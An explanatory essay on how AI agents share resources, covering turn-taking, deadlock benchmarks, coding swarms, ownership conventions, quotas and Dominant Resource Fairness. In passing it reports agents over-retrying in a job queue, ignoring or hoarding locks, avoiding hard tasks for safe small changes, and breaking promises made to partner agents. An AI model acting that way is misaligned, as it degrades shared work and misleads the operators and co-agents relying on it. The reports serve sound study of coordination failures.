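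The most recent evidence on alternation comes from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of Snowdrift. In this game, as in the crash version, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Without messages, both agents switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 pairs running on a Qwen model. But in 514 of those pairs, the two agents chose the same action as each other in every round, and only the other 69 pairs took turns. On IBM's Granite, 526 pairs switched every round, and 107 of them took turns.

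Once both agents switch every round, their first moves determine every later round. If each agent had chosen its first move by an independent coin toss, about half the pairs would have taken turns, so the copies probably failed because they tended to open with the same action. The switching also doesn't look like a response to the partner, because the agents switched just as regularly in Harmony, where one action is always better and there is no reason to alternate. In Battle of the Sexes, two agents with this habit and the same opening move would have appeared to take turns perfectly.

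Predicting the other player's next move, which helped GPT-4, is enough for some kinds of turn-taking but not others. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents that choose the best reply to the move they predict eventually play an equilibrium of the single round, if they learn to predict accurately. In the crash version, one agent running alone is such an equilibrium, so alternation can last. In the slowdown version, the only equilibrium is for both to run. To alternate there, an agent must also consider what it would lose on later nights by running tonight.

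### How much random retry wastes

The mathematics of random retry goes back to ALOHAnet, a radio network that the University of Hawaii built around 1970 to link computers on different islands. In the slotted version, time is a series of slots that each fit one transmission. Suppose n agents each try in every slot with probability p. A slot succeeds if exactly one agent tries. The chance that a particular agent tries and the other n − 1 don't is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n agents could be the one, so the share of slots that succeed is

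S = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A higher p fills more empty slots but also causes more collisions. The derivative of S with respect to p is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²(1 − np), which is positive when p is below 1/n and negative above it. The best choice is therefore p = 1/n, so that one agent tries per slot on average. This gives

S = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The share of slots used successfully is 50% for two agents, 41% for five and 39% for ten. As the number of agents grows, the share approaches 1/e, or about 37%. At that limit, another 37% of slots are empty and collisions ruin the remaining 26%. A working rotation or queue could fill every slot if there were enough jobs.

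Even a 37% success rate requires the agents to know how many of them are competing. If a large number of agents each try twice as often as they should, 27% of slots succeed, and if they try four times as often, only 7% do. Agents that fail then retry alongside new arrivals, which makes the crowding worse. The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which an agent doubles the range of its random waiting time after each collision. The agents then slow down under heavy load without counting one another. They can also avoid many collisions by checking whether the resource is busy before they try, which the formula doesn't account for.

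Backoff depends on restraint, though. If ten agents each try with probability 1/10, each succeeds in about 4% of slots. If one agent instead tries in every slot, it succeeds in 39% and the other nine get nothing. If two agents do this, every attempt fails. Random retry therefore works well when one company writes the retry rule for every device. Agents that choose their own rule have a reason to retry too often, as those in Anthropic's job-queue experiment did.

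### Deadlock and its cures

When a job needs two resources, agents can block one another even if the lock on each resource works correctly. In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, five philosophers share five forks, one between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they deadlock.

One way to prevent deadlock is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and require each philosopher to take the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 must then start with fork 1, on the opposite side from everyone else's first fork. In a deadlock, all five would hold one fork and wait for another. Each would be waiting for a higher-numbered fork than the one they held, so the numbers would have to keep rising all the way around the table, which is impossible because the circle ends where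 it began. The rule works only if everyone follows it, but an operator that controls the locks can refuse requests made out of order.

Time limits can also break the deadlock. A philosopher who can't get the second fork within, say, a minute puts down the first and tries again. But if all five start together and have the same limit, they will all give up and try again together, and may never eat. Programmers call this livelock. Adding a random delay before each new attempt breaks the pattern.

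The table could also have an arbiter, such as a waiter who lets at most four philosophers reach for forks at a time. Even if each of the four holds one fork, the fifth is within reach of at least one of them, who can then eat. The philosophers only have to obey the arbiter, but none of them can eat if it fails.

### What DPBench found

In *DPBench*, Najmul Hasan and Prashanth BusiReddyGari put five copies of a language model at the table. At each step, an agent could grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release what it held or wait. An agent with both forks ate and put them down automatically. The default instructions explained what a deadlock is and told the agents to avoid one. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes of up to 30 steps.

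When all five agents acted at once, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%, but they ate less often than the GPT, Claude and Grok agents.

These rates depend partly on how the benchmark defines deadlock. It counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and no agent has two, although an agent could still put a fork down at the next step. It also counts episodes that run out of time before every agent has eaten enough. That helps explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a 60% deadlock rate even when its agents acted one at a time. They spent about 36% of their actions waiting, which led to long standoffs but not the classic circular wait.

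Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
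| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered agents start on the right, odd-numbered on the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

The odd–even rule works because it makes some neighbours reach for the same fork first. One of them gets it and the other waits empty-handed, so the agents can't all hold one fork each. The rule produced the most meals for a group of five. It also divided them the most unequally of the deadlock-free set-ups, perhaps because the simulation always gave a contested fork to the lowest-numbered agent.

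A single round of messages may fail because everyone states a plan at once and cannot revise it, so two agents can both announce "I run tonight." With three rounds, agents can adjust to one another, although the Gemini agents still did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Ten agents did better than five, even though large groups usually have more trouble. A deadlock in this game requires every agent to get stuck at once, which is less likely with ten agents.

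The results support only part of the two researchers' conclusion that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines whether agents coordinate. The protocol clearly mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested most of the protocol changes only on that model. Under identical rules, the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%. Each zero in the table also comes from only 20 episodes.

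Newer models still deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave five agents five turns each, in random order, and made eating a separate action. Groups running Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, those running Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, and those running GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules differ from those of the first benchmark, so we can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since then.

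Avoiding deadlock doesn't guarantee that any work gets done. The Claude Opus 4.7 groups averaged only 2.6 meals an episode. Agents on Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, deadlocked in 17% of episodes and never ate. They still got a combined score of 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the score included credit for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone had eaten.

### Coding agents with a shared lock

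Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, met similar problems in practice when it put many agents to work on one software project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes the first design, in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. An agent would check the file, claim a task and update its status, using a lock so that no two agents could claim the same task.

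Some agents held the lock too long, and others never released it. Agents also crashed while holding it, asked for it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. A lease would have dealt with the forgotten locks and the crashes, but it wouldn't have stopped agents from ignoring the lock. To prevent that, the file system has to reject writes from any agent that doesn't hold the lock.

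Even when the agents used the lock correctly, 20 of them produced only as much as two or three would, and they spent most of their time waiting. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of its working time, at most 1/f agents can stay busy. The slowdown would be consistent with each agent needing the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Lin doesn't report this fraction, and his account is a company's description of its own system, without run counts or a controlled comparison.

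Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which lets every agent read the file freely but rejects an agent's change if the file has changed since that agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust than locking. Agents no longer queued to use the file, but they began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, so the project still made little progress. Cursor eventually gave planning and coding to separate agents.

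### The cost of waiting

Turn-taking can leave a resource idle while agents wait for it. Suppose 20 agents share a processor in a fixed rotation of one-hour slots. A job that becomes ready at a random moment waits ten hours on average, even if no other agent has anything to run. If each agent has work for only a third of its slots, the processor is idle two-thirds of the time.

A queue avoids that waste, but waits grow sharply as the resource fills up. In the simplest standard model, jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary widely, and the resource is busy for a fraction ρ of the time. The average wait is then

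average wait = average job length × ρ/(1 − ρ)

At 50% use, a job waits as long as an average job takes to run. At 90% use, it waits nine times as long, and at 95%, 19 times as long. Operators that want short queues therefore have to leave some capacity unused.

The average also doesn't show what happens to urgent jobs. In a first-come, first-served queue, an urgent ten-minute job that arrives just after a six-hour job has started must wait almost six hours. The operator could let urgent jobs go first, but unless agents must give something up to claim urgency, every agent has a reason to call its own job urgent.

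Agents may leave urgent work waiting even when they have the power to move it forward. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a fully booked clinic in which each patient had a separate agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. When agents on Claude Opus 5 missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine visit. This accounted for 75% of missed patients when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and 57% when the facts arrived over several calls. (Agents sharing a queue for merging code likewise rarely put the most valuable changes first.)

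Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents clearer rules: give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish each booking before ending the call. With these rules, the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single Opus 5 agent that handled every caller reached 84.3%.

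## Dividing the ground: separation by domain

Agents don't have to wait for one another if each has its own part of the resource. Under domain separation, two agents can work at the same time on different processors, different files of a program or different radio frequencies. Companies can also divide a market by region or type of customer, although competition law usually treats that as collusion.

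This kind of division needs boundaries that every agent can recognise. Files and numbered processors have clear boundaries, but two agents can reasonably disagree about whether a change falls inside "the part of the app that users see".

Domains should also have few dependencies on one another. Suppose agent A changes a function so that it returns seconds instead of milliseconds, while agent B writes code in another file that expects milliseconds. Neither agent has edited the other's file, but the program now gives the wrong times.

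The agents also need a rule for tasks and resources that no one has claimed, such as a newly discovered bug or a newly installed processor. Without one, they may all rush to it or all leave it alone. The usual rule is first come, first served, which rewards agents for claiming things before they need them. If there is no penalty for extra claims, an agent can claim fifty files and work on only three. An operator can limit the number of claims or let them expire, as leases do.

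### Why the holder keeps it

Ownership can be stable even if nobody enforces it and the owner is no stronger than its rivals. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith showed this in the 1970s with a game in which two animals contest a territory.

Suppose the territory is worth 10. A "hawk" always fights for it. A "dove" gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 14 through injury, so each averages −2, the same as in a crash on the shared processor. Maynard Smith added a strategy he called "bourgeois", which is to fight if you arrived first and give way if you arrived second. The table shows the row agent's average payoff if each agent arrives first half the time.

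| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bourgeois | −1 | 7.5 | 5 |

Once every agent plays bourgeois, switching to hawk lowers an agent's average payoff from 5 to 4, because half the agents it meets arrived first and fight back. Switching to dove lowers it to 2.5. The convention is therefore self-enforcing. A population of only hawks and doves would settle at five hawks for every two doves, with an average payoff of about 1.4.

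This works only if the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the territory. If an injury reduced an agent's payoff by only 6, two hawks would average 2 each, as in the slowdown version of the processor example. A hawk among bourgeois agents would then average 6, which is more than they would get, so ownership would need an enforcer.

Both sides must also agree on who was there first. The zoologist N. B. Davies reported in 1978 that male speckled wood butterflies holding a patch of sunlight drove off intruders within seconds. When he got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, their contest lasted about ten times as long. Later biologists have disputed whether ownership alone decides these contests. Software can prevent such disputes by recording claims in one place and accepting only the first for each resource.

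### The cost of fixed shares

Suppose agents A and B each own four of eight processors. A has work for six and B has work for one. A uses its four and B uses one, so three processors stand idle while A is two short. If they shared all eight, they would use seven.

A fixed split wastes more capacity when the agents are busy at different times. Suppose two agents share eight processors, and each needs two on half of all days and six on the other half. If their needs are independent, a fixed split of four each keeps six processors busy on average, while a pool keeps seven busy. If both always need the same number, either arrangement keeps six busy on average. Pooling therefore gains little for copies of one model that do similar work on similar schedules.

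B could lend A its idle processors, but it needs a way to get them back. If A's jobs run for days and nobody can interrupt them, B has a reason to leave the processors idle in case it needs them tomorrow.

A fixed assignment can also keep agents away from the areas where they would find the most. Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws, using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 flaws, using 27 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside the directories assigned to the other agents. Inside those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so much of the difference came from where the agents were free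 to look.

### Claiming tasks in shared code

Agents that write software together usually work on separate copies and then merge their changes into a main version. If two agents have changed the same lines, the merging software can't determine which version to keep and reports a merge conflict.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no lead agent and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. Git, the system that stored the code, accepted only the first such file, so any other agent that tried to claim the task had to choose a different one. A claim reserved the task but not the files the agent had to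 change, so merge conflicts were frequent, though the agents could generally resolve them.

The method worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. Then they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

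Carlini got the agents making progress again by dividing the work in a new way. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile a random majority of the kernel's files and left the rest to the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve one of those remaining files, and an agent could narrow it down further. Different agents now found different bugs in different files. But some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler compiled both, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

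The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, with GCC's help for one start-up stage on some machines. Towards the end, though, new features often broke old ones. Claiming tasks had kept the agents from duplicating work, but the tasks still depended on one another.

### Avoiding conflict by avoiding each other

Anthropic's August 2026 study, the source of the branch-name and job-queue experiments, also measured how agents divide a larger project. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own machine, and agents in the same swarm shared a forum and a code repository. They submitted work through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version.

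Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end, along with a measure of code sharing. The measure averages the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote itself. If an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another, its score is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.28. An agent that never touches anyone else's files scores 0.

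| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by hardly working together. The instructions made little difference, whether Anthropic let agents form their own teams, told them which kinds of team to form or appointed one agent as chief executive.

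Anthropic treats the low sharing as a coordination failure. But agents that divide work by domain would also keep to separate files, and this does no harm if the parts fit together. We can't tell from the experiment whether the parts fit, because all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. Sonnet 5's agents shared code and merged most of it, and their games were poor too.

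### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents' separate work still functions once merged. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent adds one new feature without seeing the other's assignment or copy of the code, but the two can exchange messages at any time. They succeed only if their changes merge and the result passes the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to make sure the features were compatible.

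Pairs of agents on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would be expected if each added agent brought another feature that had to work. But if features failed independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, which is higher than the larger groups achieved.

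Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. Yet pairs that could exchange messages didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). In one case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges and kept to them, and their changes merged cleanly, but the program failed because they had never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

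The researchers also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because the two were working on separate copies. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. The tasks are also hard for pairs by design, since the reference solutions for the two features conflicted in 77% of them.

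Agents can see each other's changes sooner if they work on a single copy. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) proposes that agents coordinate by watching the shared code change, without sending messages. The system merges their edits automatically with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which ensures that all agents end up with identical text. The merged code may still not work, because the method doesn't check what the code means.

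*AgentRoom* (2026) adds explicit claims to such a workspace. An agent can claim a file, release it, see which agent holds each file and send notes to the others. The software refuses a second claim on the same file. But an agent could still edit a file it hadn't claimed, so the system relies on agents to respect the claims.

On a task to build a financial ledger, two agents that worked separately and merged their work at the end scored lower than one agent alone. With AgentRoom, two agents scored 0.213 higher than that pair, and quality peaked at two agents. The shared workspace by itself helped only a little. Instructions to collaborate added 0.013 to the score, and the claim and message tools added another 0.081, though both figures come from very few runs.

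A language model judged the quality of the code, and the agents wrote the only tests. The project's first results had also been inflated. Its scoring method had rewarded volume of code, and a bug had kept the agents from sharing their edits. The remaining, modest claim is that two agents with these tools are less likely than a lone agent to give up on a hard task, and that their results vary less.

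Dividing shared text by line works better for code than for prose, because most changes to code are local, while an agent that reorganises a page of notes can alter every line. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes agents that kept shared notes and merged them with Git. Merging this way discarded more finished work than any other method the company tried.

### Redrawing boundaries in a large swarm

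Cursor's earlier swarm wasted much of its time on a shared lock, so the company gave planning and coding to separate agents. Planner agents split a goal into parts and hand them to worker agents, which write the code. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes what went wrong with this division and how Cursor changed it. Cursor tested the old and new versions by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual.

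In the old version, planners that didn't know about each other designed the same component in different ways, and planners that did sometimes undid each other's changes to a file. Some files also attracted so many small additions that they grew enormous and edits to them constantly collided. The table compares runs in which xAI's Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding.

| | Old swarm, about two hours | New swarm, four hours |
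|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In the new version, planners must make sure that no two parts of the project settle the same design question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision links to it. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up. A neutral agent resolves the remaining merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own.

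Cursor also had to let worker agents cross boundaries, because they had been avoiding the core code even when it needed to change. They can now make a small change outside their own area and leave a comment explaining it. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, which leads the agents responsible for that code to the comment.

After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite that the agents had never seen, depending on the models used, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one wrote 9,908.

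Lin changed many things at once, so his comparison can't show which change mattered most. A neutral agent isn't enough by itself. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that an agent meant to resolve conflicts in an earlier Cursor swarm created more bottlenecks than it removed. The new arbiter may cope better because far fewer conflicts reach it.

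### Why proofs divide so well

Once an agent has proved a mathematical statement, other agents can use it without knowing how the proof works, a property most software lacks. If the first agent writes the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, the others don't have to trust that agent either. The statement specifies exactly what one agent can expect from another's work, so no agent has to guess a partner's parameter values.

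Agents still have to track which statements depend on which. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, reports that when Anthropic first set agents to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work. It describes the platform that solved the problem by keeping a map of the dependencies. Each statement also had its own file, which an agent could compile separately. Dozens of agents then finished the proof in 11 days.

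*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second attempt without the platform. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from the first proof. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database that could handle requests from all 1,000 at once. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

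A report from the Russian news site iXBT, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), explains how 1,000 AI agents divided the work of reconstructing a proof of Fermat's theorem. The lead first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes to prove. Later, helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead. About 750 of them worked on the hardest statement, which they split into 2,418 subtasks, some nested ten levels deep.

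If the original groups had been permanent, most of the agents would have finished early or stayed stuck while the hardest statement still needed work. The agents avoided this problem by dividing the work again whenever they learned more about it. However, this was a single run, and the agents started with material from a finished proof.

### Rival radios in one band

These coding and proof-writing agents were all teammates, and none had a principal who would gain if another agent's work failed. Agents with different users may divide shared ground less well. Paliskara and colleagues tested four settings, including a shared codebase and a shared budget. In each, the group did worse when every user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

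Governments have traditionally separated rival radio operators by giving each licence holder its own band, because two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. If a licence holder transmits for one hour a day, its band goes unused for the other 23.

In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge to test whether radios could divide frequencies among themselves. Each team built a network of autonomous radios, and in each match several of these networks had to share one band without a central allocator. The matches took place at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on Colosseum, a large emulator that reproduced how signals travel between real locations.

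The teams' networks used different designs, so they could not be expected to understand one another's transmissions. DARPA therefore gave them a common language, the Collaborative Intelligent Radio Network (CIRN) Interaction Language, and a separate channel for using it. A network could report which frequencies it was using and when, where its radios were and how well it was meeting its communication targets. Each network decided for itself whether to change frequencies, lower its power or do neither in response to these reports.

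A team scored points when its network delivered traffic, such as voice calls or video, to a required standard. In the later rounds, DARPA also set a threshold, and if any network in the match fell below it, every team received the weakest network's score. Once all the networks were above it, each team kept its own score.

Suppose the threshold is 20, and network A earns 30 points while B earns 12. Because B is below the threshold, both teams score 12. If A gives up some frequencies, so that its total falls to 24 and B's rises to 21, each team scores its own network's total, and A's score doubles from 12 to 24. Once both networks are above the threshold, A has no reason to give up more frequencies.

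In a tournament, a team that expects to lose can exploit the rule by staying below the threshold, which holds everyone to the same low score and gives that team a tie instead of a defeat. Every network also has to be able to reach the threshold, or a single faulty radio design can ruin the match for everyone.

GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, won the final in Los Angeles in October 2019 and received $2 million. The ranking shows that its radios did better than the other teams' under these rules, but not how much any team gained over a fixed division of the band. The radios had no allocator but still depended on an operator, DARPA, which supplied the language, measured the results and rewarded generosity.

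Radio boundaries also use up spectrum. Transmitters leak some energy into neighbouring frequencies, so users leave empty gaps between the frequencies they use. If ten networks divide a band of 20 megahertz and leave half a megahertz between neighbours, the nine gaps take up 4.5 megahertz, almost a quarter of the band.

### When domains beat turns

Taking turns can be faster than dividing a resource, even if the parts are independent. Suppose A and B each have a job that would take one hour on all eight processors or two hours on four. If they split the processors, both jobs finish after two hours, but if they take turns with all eight, one finishes after one hour and the other after two. Turns are better because each job can use all eight processors. Splitting is better if neither job can use more than four, since both then finish after two hours instead of one after two and the other after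 four.

Dependencies change the comparison. The computer scientist Fred Brooks pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if every part of a project must be coordinated with every other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Suppose one agent could finish a project in 60 hours. If n agents divide it equally, and each must spend half an hour settling details with every other agent, the time needed is

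hours = 60/n + 0.5 × (n − 1)

If every agent had to settle details with all the others, eleven agents would finish fastest, in about 10.5 hours. Sixty would need 30.5 hours, and 120 would need 60, the same as one agent working alone. But if each agent only had to settle details with two neighbours, 60 agents would finish in two hours. The number of agents that can usefully share a project therefore depends on how many others each one has to consult.

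Agents can often divide most of what they share into separate domains and take turns only where those domains meet. Cursor's swarm does this when it closes an oversized file to every agent except the one splitting it. Separation fails if the whole job is in dispute, as it was when 16 agents all hit the same bug in the Linux kernel, or if the agents' principals have ordered incompatible changes to the same system.

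## Quotas, prices and budgets set by an operator

When agents can neither take turns on their own nor agree on a division, an operator can impose an arrangement. This is external enforcement, in which an operator or another third party prevents or penalizes violations. If the processor rejects agent B's job on A's night, B can't exceed its share, but if the operator fines B afterwards, B can still weigh the fine against what it would gain.

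### Five controls

Operators of shared computers mostly combine five controls. A quota caps how much an agent can use in a period, such as a million tokens a day. A rate limit caps how fast it can send requests. Priority tiers determine which agent's jobs run first. Separate machines, real or virtual, give each agent its own memory and processors. A gateway is a program that every request must pass through, where the operator can count, delay or refuse it.

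| Control | What it makes impossible | What it only discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Using more than the cap | Wasteful use, which comes out of the agent's own allowance |
| Rate limit | Sending requests above the limit for long | Pointless retries, for the same reason |
| Priority tiers | Running a low-tier job while a high-tier one waits | Exaggerating urgency, and only if the higher tier costs something |
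| Separate machines | Using up another agent's memory or processors | Holding idle machines, if the operator charges for them |
| Gateway | Reaching the shared service unseen | Harmful requests of a permitted kind, since the log names the sender |

All of this assumes that the operator can tell the agents apart. A principal that opens ten accounts gets ten quotas.

Rate limits usually allow short bursts. In the common design, an agent's allowance refills steadily up to a maximum. If it refills at 100 requests a minute and holds at most 50, an agent that has been idle can send 150 requests in the first minute and 100 a minute after that. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where each background program sent 30 requests a second, this limit would have rejected about 94% of them. But limiting the number of requests doesn't limit their size, and one request to a language model can take thousands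 of times as much computing as another.

Individual caps rule out overload only if their total doesn't exceed capacity. Suppose ten agents share a server that can handle 600 requests a minute. With a limit of 60 each, they can never overload it, but a busy agent can't use what the others leave idle. With a limit of 100 each, the server can handle the load as long as no more than six are busy at once. If each is busy 30% of the time, independently of the others, they exceed capacity about 1% of the time. If they are copies that all get busy together, they exceed it 30% of the time.

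A cap that covers a whole group can also let one member hurt the rest. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, describes how the cloud slows down every agent on a company's account when one agent exceeds a shared quota. AWS recommends tracking each agent's token use, running user-facing agents on their own infrastructure and buying reserved model capacity for agents that can't wait. It also suggests combining several warning signs, such as queue length and token use, into one score. When the score gets too high, the system automatically denies tools to low-priority agents.

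The team gave each of the 1,000 agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem its own virtual machine after a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents, according to Martin. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Each virtual machine connected only to a gateway that passed on requests to the language model, the code repository and the database. Agents could no longer use up one another's memory, but one could still have filled the shared database with misleading notes, because the gateway allowed agents to write there.

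Users can also obey a limit while defeating its purpose. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of conference slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples. One cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, and users who found the map quota too low ran map tasks in their reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, and some users met the target by running loops that did nothing.

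### Dividing several resources at once

For a single resource, the standard rule is max-min fairness. The operator offers each agent an equal share and, if one needs less, divides the rest among the others. If three agents share a processor and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. An agent gains nothing it can use by asking for more than it needs.

Most jobs need several resources, so an equal share is no longer obvious. An operator might add each agent's percentage of the processors to its percentage of the memory and make the totals equal. Ghodsi and colleagues show that this can leave an agent worse off than if the cluster were simply split in half. In their example, agents A and B share 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of B's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Equal totals give A 15 tasks and B 20. A then holds 43% of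 the processors and 43% of the memory, but with half of the cluster to itself it could have run 17 tasks.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule that compares agents only by their dominant resources. An agent's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. Its dominant share is the fraction of that supply it holds. Whenever there is room, the scheduler runs the next task from the agent with the smallest dominant share.

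Suppose the cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors left | Memory left |
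|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each holds two-thirds of its dominant resource. If they had split the cluster evenly, A could have run only two tasks and B only one.

### When overstating needs pays

Suppose A claims that each of its tasks needs 8 GB when it needs only 4. If the scheduler can allocate resources for fractions of a task, A gets 14.4 GB but only 1.8 processors, so it completes 1.8 tasks rather than three. If A doubles its processor claim instead, the processors run out sooner and it completes 2.25 tasks.

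This holds for any false claim. The scheduler stops when some resource runs out, and at that point all agents have the same dominant share. To run more tasks by lying, A would need more of its true dominant resource, so the scheduler would have to calculate a higher share for A than when A tells the truth. The scheduler keeps shares equal, so the other agents' shares would be higher too. All the agents would then hold more of the resource that runs out when A tells the truth, which is impossible because all of it is already allocated.

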